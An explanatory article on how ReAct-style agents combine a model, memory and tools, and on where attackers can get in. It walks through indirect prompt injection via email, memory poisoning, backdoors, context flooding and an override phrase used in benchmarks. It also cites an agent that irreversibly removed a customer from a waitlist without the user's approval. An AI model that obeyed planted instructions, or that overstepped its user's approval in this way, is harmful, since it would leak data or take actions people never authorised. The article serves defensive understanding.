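# Model, memory and tools in ReAct-style AI agents, and where attackers can get in

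## What is a ReAct agent, and what do its model, memory and tools each do?

A ReAct agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by alternating between writing out its reasoning and using external tools, such as a search engine or a mail account. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting" and comes from a 2022 paper by researchers at Princeton University and Google. Many assistants that write software, search the web or manage an inbox follow a version of this pattern.

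A language model takes in text and produces text that is likely to follow it. Training on a very large body of writing lets it answer questions or draft a plan, but it can only produce text. The text it can read at one time is its context window. An earlier conversation affects its answer only if another program puts that conversation back into the window.

That other program is the orchestrator, which is ordinary software with no intelligence of its own. It assembles the context, sends it to the model and checks the output. If the model has written an answer, the orchestrator shows it to the user. If the model has written a tool call (the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with), the orchestrator passes the call to the tool, adds the tool's output to the context and runs the model again. The model only writes the text of the call, and software with access to the user's calendar or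 mailbox carries it out.

### The loop

Before ReAct, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, but it gets no outside information that could correct a mistaken step. In other systems, models issued actions without reasoning in words about the goal. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) puts thoughts and actions into a single sequence, and its notation shows how simple this is to do.

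At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment and takes an action aₜ from a set A of permitted actions. Its context is the record of everything so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each possible next action given that context. Here the policy is the language model, which reads the context and writes what comes next. Choosing the right action can be difficult because it may depend on several inferences that aren't written in the context.

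ReAct addresses this by enlarging the set of actions from A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from L, called a thought, produces no observation and only lengthens the context: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). The model can then read its unfinished reasoning at the next step.

A tool call always adds to the agent's context, as a thought does, but it may also change the environment. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool as a function that takes the call's arguments and the environment's current state s, and returns an observation and a new state s′. A thought isn't passed to such a function, so it leaves s unchanged.

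For their main experiments, Yao and colleagues put a few worked examples into the prompt of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without retraining it. Each example was a human-written sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. For question answering, a thought came before every action. For long household or shopping tasks, the examples included only occasional thoughts, leaving the model to determine when to write one.

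### A meeting to move

Suppose an assistant has tools to read and edit a calendar, read and send mail, and save notes. Its user asks it to move Thursday's meeting with Ana to Friday and tell her. The table shows the run from start to finish.

| Step | What the model writes | What the tool returns | What the context holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions, the user's request, and a saved note that Ana prefers mornings |
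| 1 | Thought: find the meeting and a free slot on Friday morning | Nothing | The same, plus this thought |
| 2 | Action: read the calendar for Thursday and Friday | Ana, Thursday 15:00, half an hour; Friday free from 9:00 to 12:00 | The same, plus the call and the two days' entries |
| 3 | Thought: the morning is free; see whether Ana has written about Friday | Nothing | The same, plus this thought |
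| 4 | Action: search the mail for recent messages from Ana | One message, in which Ana mentions a dentist's appointment until ten on Friday | The same, plus the call and Ana's own words |
| 5 | Thought: 10:30 leaves her time to get back | Nothing | The same, plus this thought |
| 6 | Action: move the calendar entry to Friday 10:30 | Confirmation of the change | The same, plus the call and the confirmation |
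| 7 | Action: send Ana a mail with the new time | Confirmation that the mail has gone | The same, plus the text of the mail and the confirmation |
| 8 | Action: save a note that the meeting is now on Friday at 10:30 | Confirmation that the note is in the store | The same, plus the note and the confirmation |
| 9 | Final answer: the meeting is on Friday at 10:30 and Ana knows | Nothing | The complete record of the session |

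In the notation above, with step numbers as subscripts and o₀ for the starting material, the context after step 4 is (o₀, â₁, a₂, o₂, â₃, a₄, o₄). Everything added to the context stays there. Only the calls at steps 6, 7 and 8 changed anything outside it. The calls at steps 2 and 4 just brought text in, and from step 4 onwards the context contains a sentence that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Ana's remark about the dentist is in the same stream of text as the user's request and helped to set the time of the meeting, as the user would want. Because outside text can influence the agent's actions in this way, combining a model, memory and tools gives an attacker openings that a plain chatbot lacks.

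### What ReAct gained and lost in 2022

Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B three actions for question answering: search for a Wikipedia page by name, look up a string on that page, and finish with an answer. They tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and on FEVER, whose claims must be marked as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The household tasks came from ALFWorld, a text game in which the player finds and moves objects, and the shopping tasks from WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products.

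| Test (score in per cent) | Reasoning alone | Acting alone | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact match | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| FEVER, accuracy | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld, success (best of six prompts) | no figure | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop, success | no figure | 30.1 | 40.0 |

On HotpotQA, the model did slightly worse when it looked things up than when it reasoned from memory. It scored highest on both question sets with methods that switched between ReAct and a majority vote over many chains of thought, reaching 35.1 on HotpotQA and 64.6 on FEVER. Systems trained specifically for these tasks scored much higher, at 67.5 and 89.5.

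To see why, the researchers read 200 HotpotQA transcripts by hand, 50 with correct and 50 with incorrect answers from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of those with ReAct. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone, and included cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and action. A further 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned empty or irrelevant Wikipedia pages, without any attacker involved. After such a result, the model went off course and had trouble recovering.

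The researchers also proposed that people could control the agent by editing its written thoughts. In one ALFWorld game, the agent failed after writing a thought that contained a false statement. When a person deleted that statement and added some hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task. Yao and Cao (2022) presented this on Google's research blog as a new form of collaboration between people and machines, but it is a single demonstration, and the paper left systematic study to later work. The edits work because the model reads its earlier thoughts as part of the context, and nothing there shows that a thought has been altered.

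The experiments were designed to be harmless, so the agent could not edit Wikipedia or make real purchases on WebShop. According to the paper's ethics statement, models with wider powers to act might look up private information or do damage.

### The model as "brain", and the two memories

Later writers often describe such systems in anatomical terms. *Towards Hijacking the Actions of Large Language Model-based Applications* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which presents an attack through retrieved knowledge, divides a ReAct application into a "brain", the language model, and a "memory", a database. When the application receives an instruction, it fetches related knowledge from the memory and passes it to the brain. The brain breaks the task into subtasks and writes a list of actions, which external tools carry out.

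This design differs somewhat from the original 2022 ReAct agent, which had no database of its own and got its knowledge by calling a search tool. The original also chose one action at a time, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that makes a plan first and then uses tools to execute it. Agents in use mix these arrangements. In the meeting example, the orchestrator supplied the note about Ana's mornings before the model wrote anything, while the model got her mail by calling a tool.

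Zhang and colleagues, like most of the literature, separate short-term from long-term memory. Short-term memory is the log of the current session, which the right-hand column of the first table shows for a ReAct agent. It is held in the context window, which limits its size. *Large Language Model Agent*, a survey by Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), notes that practical systems have to summarise the log or keep only parts of it, and that intermediate reasoning is usually lost when the task ends.

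Long-term memory is a store outside the model that lasts from one session to the next. It may hold a company's documents, notes on a user's preferences, records of what worked and failed in earlier tasks, or reusable procedures. Luo and colleagues give the example of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and builds up a library of skills. The note from step 8 is in long-term memory, so it may still turn up in next week's session, even though that session will start with an empty log.

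Whether it turns up depends on retrieval. A store can hold far more than fits into a context window, so the software has to pick a few items, and the usual method is to compare meanings numerically. A separate, smaller model (an embedding model) converts every stored item into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a request arrives, the same model converts it into a vector q, and the software scores each stored vector d, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

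sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A simple example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. If the request to move the meeting with Ana becomes (0.9, 0.1), the note on her mornings (0.8, 0.3), and a note with the office door code (0.1, 0.9), then the note on her mornings scores 0.97 and the door code note scores 0.22. The orchestrator adds the few highest-scoring items to the rest of the model's context. Retrieving material this way and having the model use it to write an answer is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

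The score measures only similarity of subject, so a false note about Ana's mornings would score about as well as a true one. The score also doesn't depend on who wrote the note.

### What has changed since 2022

The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats ReAct's loop as the standard one for models that use tools by prompting alone, and lists extensions such as LATS, which searches over a tree of alternative thoughts and actions. However, much of the original implementation is no longer used. In 2022 the model copied the format from examples and wrote its actions as plain text, using a word such as "search" followed by the topic in brackets. Today an agent's context typically includes each tool's name and the arguments it takes, and the model writes a structured call with a value for each argument. Software can check this call before running it.

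Reasoning in ReAct agents originally came from prompting, but developers now routinely train models to reason between tool calls. An early sign of this shift appeared in the ReAct paper, where an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model further trained on 3,000 successful transcripts did better on HotpotQA than a 62-billion-parameter one under any prompting method. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of models for agent work, describes "interleaved thinking", in which the model repeats ReAct's sequence of reasoning, action and observation.

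A design choice arises here that hardly existed in 2022, namely whether old reasoning stays in the context. If it does, the history H grows by all three parts at each turn:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ (rₜ, aₜ) ⊕ oₜ

where ⊕ means "append". If the software strips the reasoning out, the history grows only by aₜ and oₜ, and the model has to work out its constraints and partial conclusions afresh each time. MiniMax's developers report consistent gains from keeping the reasoning, especially in long searches and software work, but give no figures for the comparison. In *DeepTool* (2026), keeping it improved results on all seven benchmarks. Conversation is another matter. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports a test with the model Qwen3.8-Flash in which keeping earlier reasoning improved the average margin in bargaining from 0.51 to 0.57 and lowered the average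 results in social role-play, emotional support and persuasion. Another current model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, keeps its earlier reasoning only where tool calls are involved. So the full record in the meeting example describes some present agents and not others.

Long-term memory has grown too, though whoever writes the orchestrator largely decides what an agent remembers. MiniMax gave its M2.7 model a workspace with stored skills and persistent memory. In one experiment on machine-learning competitions, the agent wrote a memory file and a critique of its own work after every attempt, and later attempts built on them over 24 hours. But in MiniMax's web search tests, the software discarded all the model's replies and all tool results once they took up more than 30% of the maximum context.

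### Does the written reasoning do the work?

ReAct's central claim was that thoughts between actions improve the actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this in ALFWorld by changing the worked examples in the prompt but not the task. A later, peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added WebShop and a baseline of acting without thoughts. The figures below are ALFWorld success rates in per cent from the later version.

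| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 (version 0613) | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct's own, thoughts between actions | 27.6 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts at all | 34.3 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| All thoughts moved to the beginning | 46.6 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Placebo thoughts without information about the task | 30 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Both examples from a different household task | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

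GPT-4 did far better without thoughts than with ReAct's, and for both OpenAI models, generic encouragement to take a deep breath worked at least as well as real guidance. All three models' success depended on whether the examples resembled the task. They almost always failed when the examples came from a different kind of chore in the same simulated house, even though most of the necessary moves were the same. Replacing object names in the examples with synonyms cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6%. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating examples similar to the task and that the thoughts contributed little.

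The dependence on examples looks solid, but the conclusion about thoughts is less certain because of Claude Opus's results. Opus was the best of the three models at using ReAct's format, and with placebo thoughts it succeeded in 16 fewer of the 60 games, losing nearly half its successes. Its advantage over acting without thoughts was only 8 games, which could be chance. The WebShop results don't help much, since success stayed in single digits under every prompt. Interleaved reasoning may not have produced the gains of 2022, and its value seems to have varied a great deal from model to model.

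The reliance on near-identical examples probably does not carry over to current agents, at least not directly, since developers now train the behaviour instead of inducing it with two sample transcripts. What the reasoning contributes is still in doubt. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), removing the scratchpad for thoughts from a pipeline for visual puzzles cut its score from 57.50% to 51.75%. The pipeline still scored far above plain chain-of-thought prompting (30.00%) because it divided up the work and checked answers by running code. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) reports that forcing a thought before every step gave no consistent benefit to customer-service agents, across models from GPT-4o to GPT-5. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning did harm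 by leading a model to skip a tool it needed or to skew a search query towards what it already assumed.

In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), researchers froze a model's reasoning just before its first tool call, had the model continue 16 times from that point, and grouped the resulting calls by intent. The calls fell into more than one group, which is a problem for anyone hoping to supervise an agent by reading its thoughts. In the meeting example, a person who approved the thought at step 5 would still have to look at the calls at steps 6 and 7 to know which entry the assistant moved and who it wrote to.

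## Why does joining a model to memory and tools open new ways in?

Someone who deceives a chatbot can make it produce bad text, which does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Someone who deceives the assistant in the meeting example can make it move a calendar entry or send an email before anyone has read its output, because the orchestrator carries out the model's tool calls with the user's permissions. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) draws the same contrast for mistakes that involve no deception. A chatbot that invents a fact produces a false statement, but an agent may plan around the invented fact and take the wrong action, sometimes irreversibly.

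This can happen without any attacker. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an AI agent that achieved what its user wanted by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved that step, and the agent couldn't reverse it. An attacker tries to cause such actions through the user's own accounts.

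### Where text crosses from one part to another

The parts of an agent exchange text at six main interfaces.

| Interface | What crosses it | Who can influence it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to model | The request, and any text or file the user adds to it | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes in | Control of the task, within the agent's permissions |
| Tool result to model | Mail, web pages, documents, calendar entries, error messages | Anyone who can write to the user or publish a page, and whoever runs the tool | Influence over the agent's next step, without an account on the system |
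| Memory to model | Stored notes, documents and procedures that resemble the request | Anyone whose text has reached the store | False facts or instructions that look like the agent's own knowledge |
| Session to memory | Notes, summaries and records of the session | Anyone whose text was in the session's context | An effect that outlasts the session |
| Tool description to model | The tool's name, purpose and arguments | The tool's developer, and anyone who can alter the description | Influence over which tool the model picks and what it puts in the call |
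| Model to tool | The name of a tool and the arguments for it | Anyone whose text has swayed the model | An action with the user's permissions |

In the meeting example, the request, the tool descriptions and the saved note cross three of these interfaces before the model writes anything. Tool results arrive at steps 2 and 4, and step 8 writes to memory. An attack can start in any of the first five rows, but it generally has to reach the last row to do more than mislead the user.

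### Trust boundaries and attackers

Some of these interfaces are also trust boundaries, where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) concentrate on two of them in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey). The first is where outside content enters the model's context, and the second is where the model's output reaches software that can run it. At the second, they advise operators to treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and check its output before running it.

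They also define the agent's trusted computing base, meaning the components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole. It comprises:

- the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and the system prompt
- the sandboxes and checks around tool execution
- the storage and issuing of passwords and keys
- the document stores and indexing software for private collections.

User input, outside content and tool output are not part of it.

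The model is part of the trusted base because the system depends on the weights being the ones its developer intended. But even a model with intact weights can produce output that reflects a stranger's text, so its output is untrusted. An operator therefore has to protect the weights and check the output.

The agent's own notes are harder to classify, and neither list includes them. The note that the assistant saves at step 8 contains a time based partly on Ana's mail, and the assistant may treat that time as fact in next week's session. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend treating every memory store as a trust boundary and checking both what is written to it and what is read back.

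Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish five classes of attacker. An external attacker has no special access and works through prompts or links. A malicious content provider doesn't need to use the agent, only to control something it will read, such as an email to the user. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a component, such as a calendar plug-in, before the operator installs it. An insider or developer can edit the system prompt or read the stored keys, and may do damage by accident. An attacker may also take over an outside service, such as the mail provider, and send back false results through a tool that is working correctly. The move from chatbot to agent helps the malicious content provider most, because a plain chatbot reads a stranger's text only if the user pastes it in.

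To compare designs, the same survey proposes counting the steps from an outsider's text to a consequential action. It represents the agent as a graph G, in which nodes are stages and arrows show which stage can influence which. If U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions, the privilege-escalation distance is

PED = min dist_G(u, π), over all u in U and π in Π

An agent's score is the length of the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action. In the meeting example, one path runs from Ana's mail to the model and then to the mail tool, a distance of 2. If the software asked the user to confirm every outgoing mail, that path would grow to 3, but the agent's score would stay at 2 as long as the assistant could still edit the calendar without asking. A chatbot without tools has no privileged action and so no path. The measure counts barriers regardless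 of their strength, so a confirmation box adds the same distance whether the user reads it or always clicks through it.

### First explanation: one stream of text

Writers on agent security give three main explanations for the power of outside text. First, the model receives instructions and data in one sequence, and nothing enforces a difference between them. David C makes this case by comparing prompt injection with an older flaw, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025.

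SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website pastes the text from a visitor's search directly into an SQL command. If that text includes characters that end the search term and start a new command, the database runs the new command. Attackers have used this trick for nearly 30 years to copy or alter whole databases. Parameterised queries prevent it. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately as a value, which the database never interprets as a command.

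Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but is harder to prevent, because a model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. A database engine handles the two differently, and parameterised queries rely on that. A model receives only a sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to favour the recruiter's instructions, but these measures only make the model less likely to obey the hidden line. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly calls delimiters and role labels useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

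David C wants organisations to manage prompt injection as an ongoing risk. He says ordinary software should limit what the system can do, and a model reading mail from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger. He warns against filtering for known bad phrases, because attackers can always reword them, and suggests watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker still refining an attempt. If the owner can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

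Two experiments from 2026 test how far models lack the distinction. The software around a current model wraps each piece of text in labels that show its role, such as user request, tool output or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) asked whether these labels determine how a model represents the text inside them. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity.

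They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The average probability it assigned to the model's reasoning being reasoning was 85% with correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. The classifier had learned from labels alone, yet it responded to style, which suggests that the model represents labels and style in much the same way and that style overrides labels when they conflict.

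The same method predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least measured confusion to 70% in the group with the most. This is a correlation, and some other feature of the more successful texts might explain it. A further test gives stronger evidence that confusion helps attacks succeed. It used planted text that imitated the target models' reasoning, and when another model reworded that text to remove the imitation but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

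Some role markers, however, differ from the rest of the text stream because they are single reserved tokens, which a model sees during its later training at real boundaries between speakers. If an outsider types the same characters into a web page, common server software turns them into the reserved token, though it could instead split them into ordinary word fragments. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, compared the two treatments of identical text. Splitting the markers cut attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four families of open models. On Qwen3-8B the difference was only 8 points, because the model still treated the forged text as a real turn based on its wording.

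So the defender controls one feature of the input that an outsider can't simply type. How much this matters depends on the model's training, and an attacker can search for ordinary tokens that the model represents similarly. The usual setting for spelling out markers also leaves those around tool output unchanged in 33 of the 67 configurations that Zhan and colleagues examined. David C's claim needs a small correction, since models do learn some difference between instructions and data, but nothing enforces it.

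### Second explanation: borrowed authority

A chatbot that summarises a web page also reads instructions and data in one stream, but the consequences are worse for an agent. Writers explain why using the "confused deputy", a problem older than language models.

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) on a system that the company Tymshare offered to many customers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the file, so the company lost its billing information.

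Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was using. His remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises access to it. To send debugging output to the billing file, the user would have needed to supply a capability for that file.

In the meeting assistant, too, the model writes an address at step 7, and the mail tool sends from the user's account regardless of whose text suggested that address. According to Wibowo and Polyzos, agents commonly act with the user's raw credentials, so a small file-editing agent may be able to delete important directories. If it deletes one, the records won't show whether the user or the agent did it.

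Authors use the term "confused deputy" in two ways. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for an authenticated user who lacks the agent's rights. If R is the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, the condition is

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them from a database that the employee isn't allowed to open. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses "confused deputy" to mean an agent that planted content has redirected towards an attacker's goal. In that case, the user may be fully authorized to use the resource, and the attacker, who has no authorization, exploits the user's access through the agent.

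The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe both kinds in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log records the attacker's actions as the trusted agent's, which delays detection.

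Hardy's compiler is only a partial analogy for an agent, because each part of the compiler's code had a fixed purpose and capabilities only had to attach the right authority to that purpose. An agent's model infers the purpose of a call from its context, part of which an attacker may have written. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that their version of the confused deputy problem, unlike the classic one, has no complete remedy, though designs that restrict authority can limit the damage.

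### Third explanation: input that acts later

A plain chatbot loses any planted text when the session ends and its context window is cleared, but long-term memory can keep that text for later sessions. In one attack that Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe, an attacker gets a text into a document collection and the software indexes it, but nothing happens until somebody makes a request similar enough to retrieve it. They compare this to a latent bug. In their catalogue of attacks, a malicious prompt affects a single session, while a poisoned index or memory can continue to have an effect for as long as the entry remains.

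The delay between saving a false note and acting on it makes attacks harder to catch. When the agent saves the note, nothing harmful has happened yet. By the time the agent acts on it, the email that supplied the note is no longer in the context, and the note may not record its source.

The delay is shorter with short-term memory, but a sentence that arrives at step 4 can still affect the tool call at step 7. Short-term memory can also lose text the agent needs. Wibowo and Polyzos describe "context flooding", in which an attacker prolongs a harmless conversation until the safety rules at the beginning drop out of the context window.

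### Six attacks on the meeting assistant

One way to test the explanations is to imagine each weakness gone and ask which attacks would still work.

| Attack | If the model never took data for instructions | If text carried only its author's authority | If nothing lasted between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's mail tells the assistant to forward the user's calendar | Fails | Fails | Works |
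| A stranger's mail gives a false new address for Ana, which the assistant saves and uses next week | Works | Fails, if the saved note keeps its author's authority | Fails |
| Ana falsely claims to be busy on Friday morning because she wants a later slot | Works | Fails, but so does the honest version of the task | Works |
| A colleague who shares the assistant asks for the user's private appointments | Works | Fails | Works |
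| The calendar tool's description asks the model to include recent mail in every call | May work, since descriptions are supposed to instruct | Fails | Works |
| Someone has trained the model to mail out files when a certain phrase appears | Works | Works, within the agent's own permissions | Works |

The single stream of text fully explains only the first attack. A false address is data, so even a model that perfectly separated data from instructions would use it. Separation still matters. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found broad agreement in the literature that prompt injection is the main way attackers get started, so attacks like the first may be much more common than one row in six suggests.

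Borrowed authority explains more of the cases in the table, but Ana's excuse shows the drawback of a strict remedy. She has no right to edit the user's calendar, yet the assistant is useful because it can move a meeting in response to her email. Software that blocked every effect of her email would block that task too. A human secretary could fall for the same excuse, and it is hard to see how any security design could prevent that without outside evidence of Ana's plans. Stored state matters only for the false address, where it lets an ordinary deception continue into a second week.

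### Entries that agents share with chatbots

Agents also inherit attacks that need neither memory nor tools. In direct prompt injection, the hostile text comes from the user. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a malicious insider who asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch to all machines and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. A chatbot without tools could at most have explained how to delete the logs.

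The last attack in the table uses a backdoor, a hidden response trained into the model and set off by a particular trigger. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) among supply-chain attacks. According to Wibowo and Polyzos, fine-tuning an existing model (training it further) on very few examples can be enough to undermine its safety training. They cite an attack in which a single malicious sample made a model answer a simple prompt with extremely long, costly output. Joining such a model to tools makes it more dangerous, since the hidden response can be a tool call and the trigger can arrive in an email from a stranger.

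### Where the three parts run together

Some components belong to more than one of the three parts, model, memory and tools. A skill file, like the skills stored by Voyager or MiniMax's agent, is stored and retrieved like a memory, but it also tells the agent how to carry out a task. Wibowo and Polyzos count stored rules as "procedural memory", alongside facts and records of past behaviour. A skill file that also contains program code is partly a tool. Separating instructions from data would not help against a tampered skill file, because the file is supposed to contain instructions.

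A sub-agent can be both a model and a tool. In one arrangement that Wibowo and Polyzos describe, a supervising agent calls other agents as if they were tools, so one model writes the request and another writes the result. If the sub-agent has read a hostile web page, its summary may contain an instruction planted there, even though the page itself never enters the supervisor's context.

Wibowo and Polyzos divide a single agent into five parts: model, memory, tools, design patterns and guardrails. Design patterns are ways of organising the work, such as the ReAct loop or a step in which the model criticises its own plan. An attacker can exploit them by keeping a ReAct agent repeating steps until it reaches its limit, or by planting a criticism that a plan is too cautious. Both attacks enter through interfaces already in the first table, so design patterns add new effects but no new entrances.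 Guardrails are the checks around the agent, including filters, human approval and other models that monitor it. They do add an entrance, because a monitoring model may read the same hostile text as the agent and be manipulated by it too.

Other surveys divide agents differently. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) divides the inside of an agent into perception, brain and action, and treats memory stores as something the agent interacts with, like its environment or other agents. That suits a store that many people can write to, but not the running log in the context window. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of 128 papers, classifies risks by component and by the interactions between components. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sorts 284 attacks from 98 sources into eight classes by how they work, arguing that the threats belong to the system as a whole. This approach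 is useful for attacks like the false address for Ana, which arrives in a tool result, passes through the model into memory and causes harm a week later through the mail tool. A classification by component could put that attack under any of the three.

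## How can the text a tool returns take over the agent's next step?

Suppose the mail search at step 4 of the meeting example returns two messages instead of one. The first is Ana's remark about the dentist. The second is from a stranger, who has put Ana's name and the word "Friday" in the subject line so that the search will find it. In one sentence of the message, the stranger asks whoever handles the mailbox to send Friday's calendar entries to the stranger's address. The stranger has no account on the system and doesn't know whether or when the assistant will read the message. This attack, in which someone plants instructions in content for an agent to read, is called indirect prompt injection.

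### From the mailbox to the next action

The mail tool works correctly and returns both messages, which the orchestrator adds to the context as the observation o₄. The model then writes its next step with probability π(â₅ | c₅), where c₅ includes the stranger's sentence. The attacker can change only the text this probability depends on and can't pick the step itself. If the attack fails, the model writes the same thought as before, that 10:30 leaves Ana time to get back. If it succeeds, the thought lists both moving the meeting and sending the calendar entries to the address in the mail as jobs to do.

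By then the stranger's request is in the context twice, once in an email and once in the model's own plan, and nothing in the plan shows that half of it came from outside. At step 6 the model reads this context and writes a call to the mail tool with the stranger's address in it. The orchestrator can check that the call has the right form. It does, so the mail tool sends the entries from the user's account, and a confirmation comes back as the next observation. The agent then moves the meeting and writes to Ana as planned. If its final answer mentions only the meeting, the user has no reason to look in the sent mail folder.

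Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an outsider could leave instructions on a web page for a search to retrieve, send them by email, or trick users into pasting them in. These instructions may be invisible to a human reader. The researchers found that invisible text on a web page reached the Bing chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser when a user had the page open. The instructions can also be very short and just tell the model to fetch longer ones from elsewhere.

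They also noticed that an attacker might only have to state a goal, because the model could work out the details. The stranger in the example doesn't need to know the name or arguments of the assistant's mail tool, since the tool descriptions are already in the model's context. The 2023 demonstrations on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4 showed that such attacks were possible, but they were examples without success rates.

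### The first large count

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) is a benchmark that measures how often the attack works. It pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, for a total of 1,054 cases. Every request needs a tool that returns text an outsider could have written, such as a product review, a shared note or an email. Thirty of the instructions are meant to cause direct harm, for example by unlocking a door or transferring money. The other 32 are meant to steal data by having the agent fetch something private and then email it out. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a "review" contains an instruction to book an appointment.

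Each test began just after the tool returned the planted text. The researchers checked whether the agent's next call was the one the attacker had requested. In the data-theft tests, GPT-4 simulated the tool and made up private data for the agent to send. The table gives success rates as percentages of valid outputs, leaving out replies that broke the required format or made no sense. The right-hand column shows the rates when a fixed phrase telling the agent to disregard its earlier instructions came before the attacker's request.

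| Agent | Planted instruction alone | With the fixed phrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ReAct prompt | 23.6 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4, trained to call tools | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5, ReAct prompt | 23.7 | 39.8 |
| GPT-3.5, trained to call tools | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Claude-2, ReAct prompt | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama2-70B, ReAct prompt | 86.9 | 88.2 |

Although the ReAct prompt instructed the agents not to make calls that could harm the user, GPT-4 followed the attacker's instructions in about a quarter of cases. Adding the fixed phrase doubled that rate but made Claude-2 less likely to comply. Zhan and colleagues suggest that such phrases make a model both more obedient and more suspicious, and the second effect seems to have been stronger in Claude-2.

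In the data-theft attacks, GPT-4 with the ReAct prompt fetched the private data in 32.7% of the valid cases. After fetching it, the agent sent the data to the attacker 97.7% of the time. Sending someone's medical records to a stranger does more damage than fetching them, so an agent that weighed each action separately should have refused the second step more often than the first. Later work took this observation much further.

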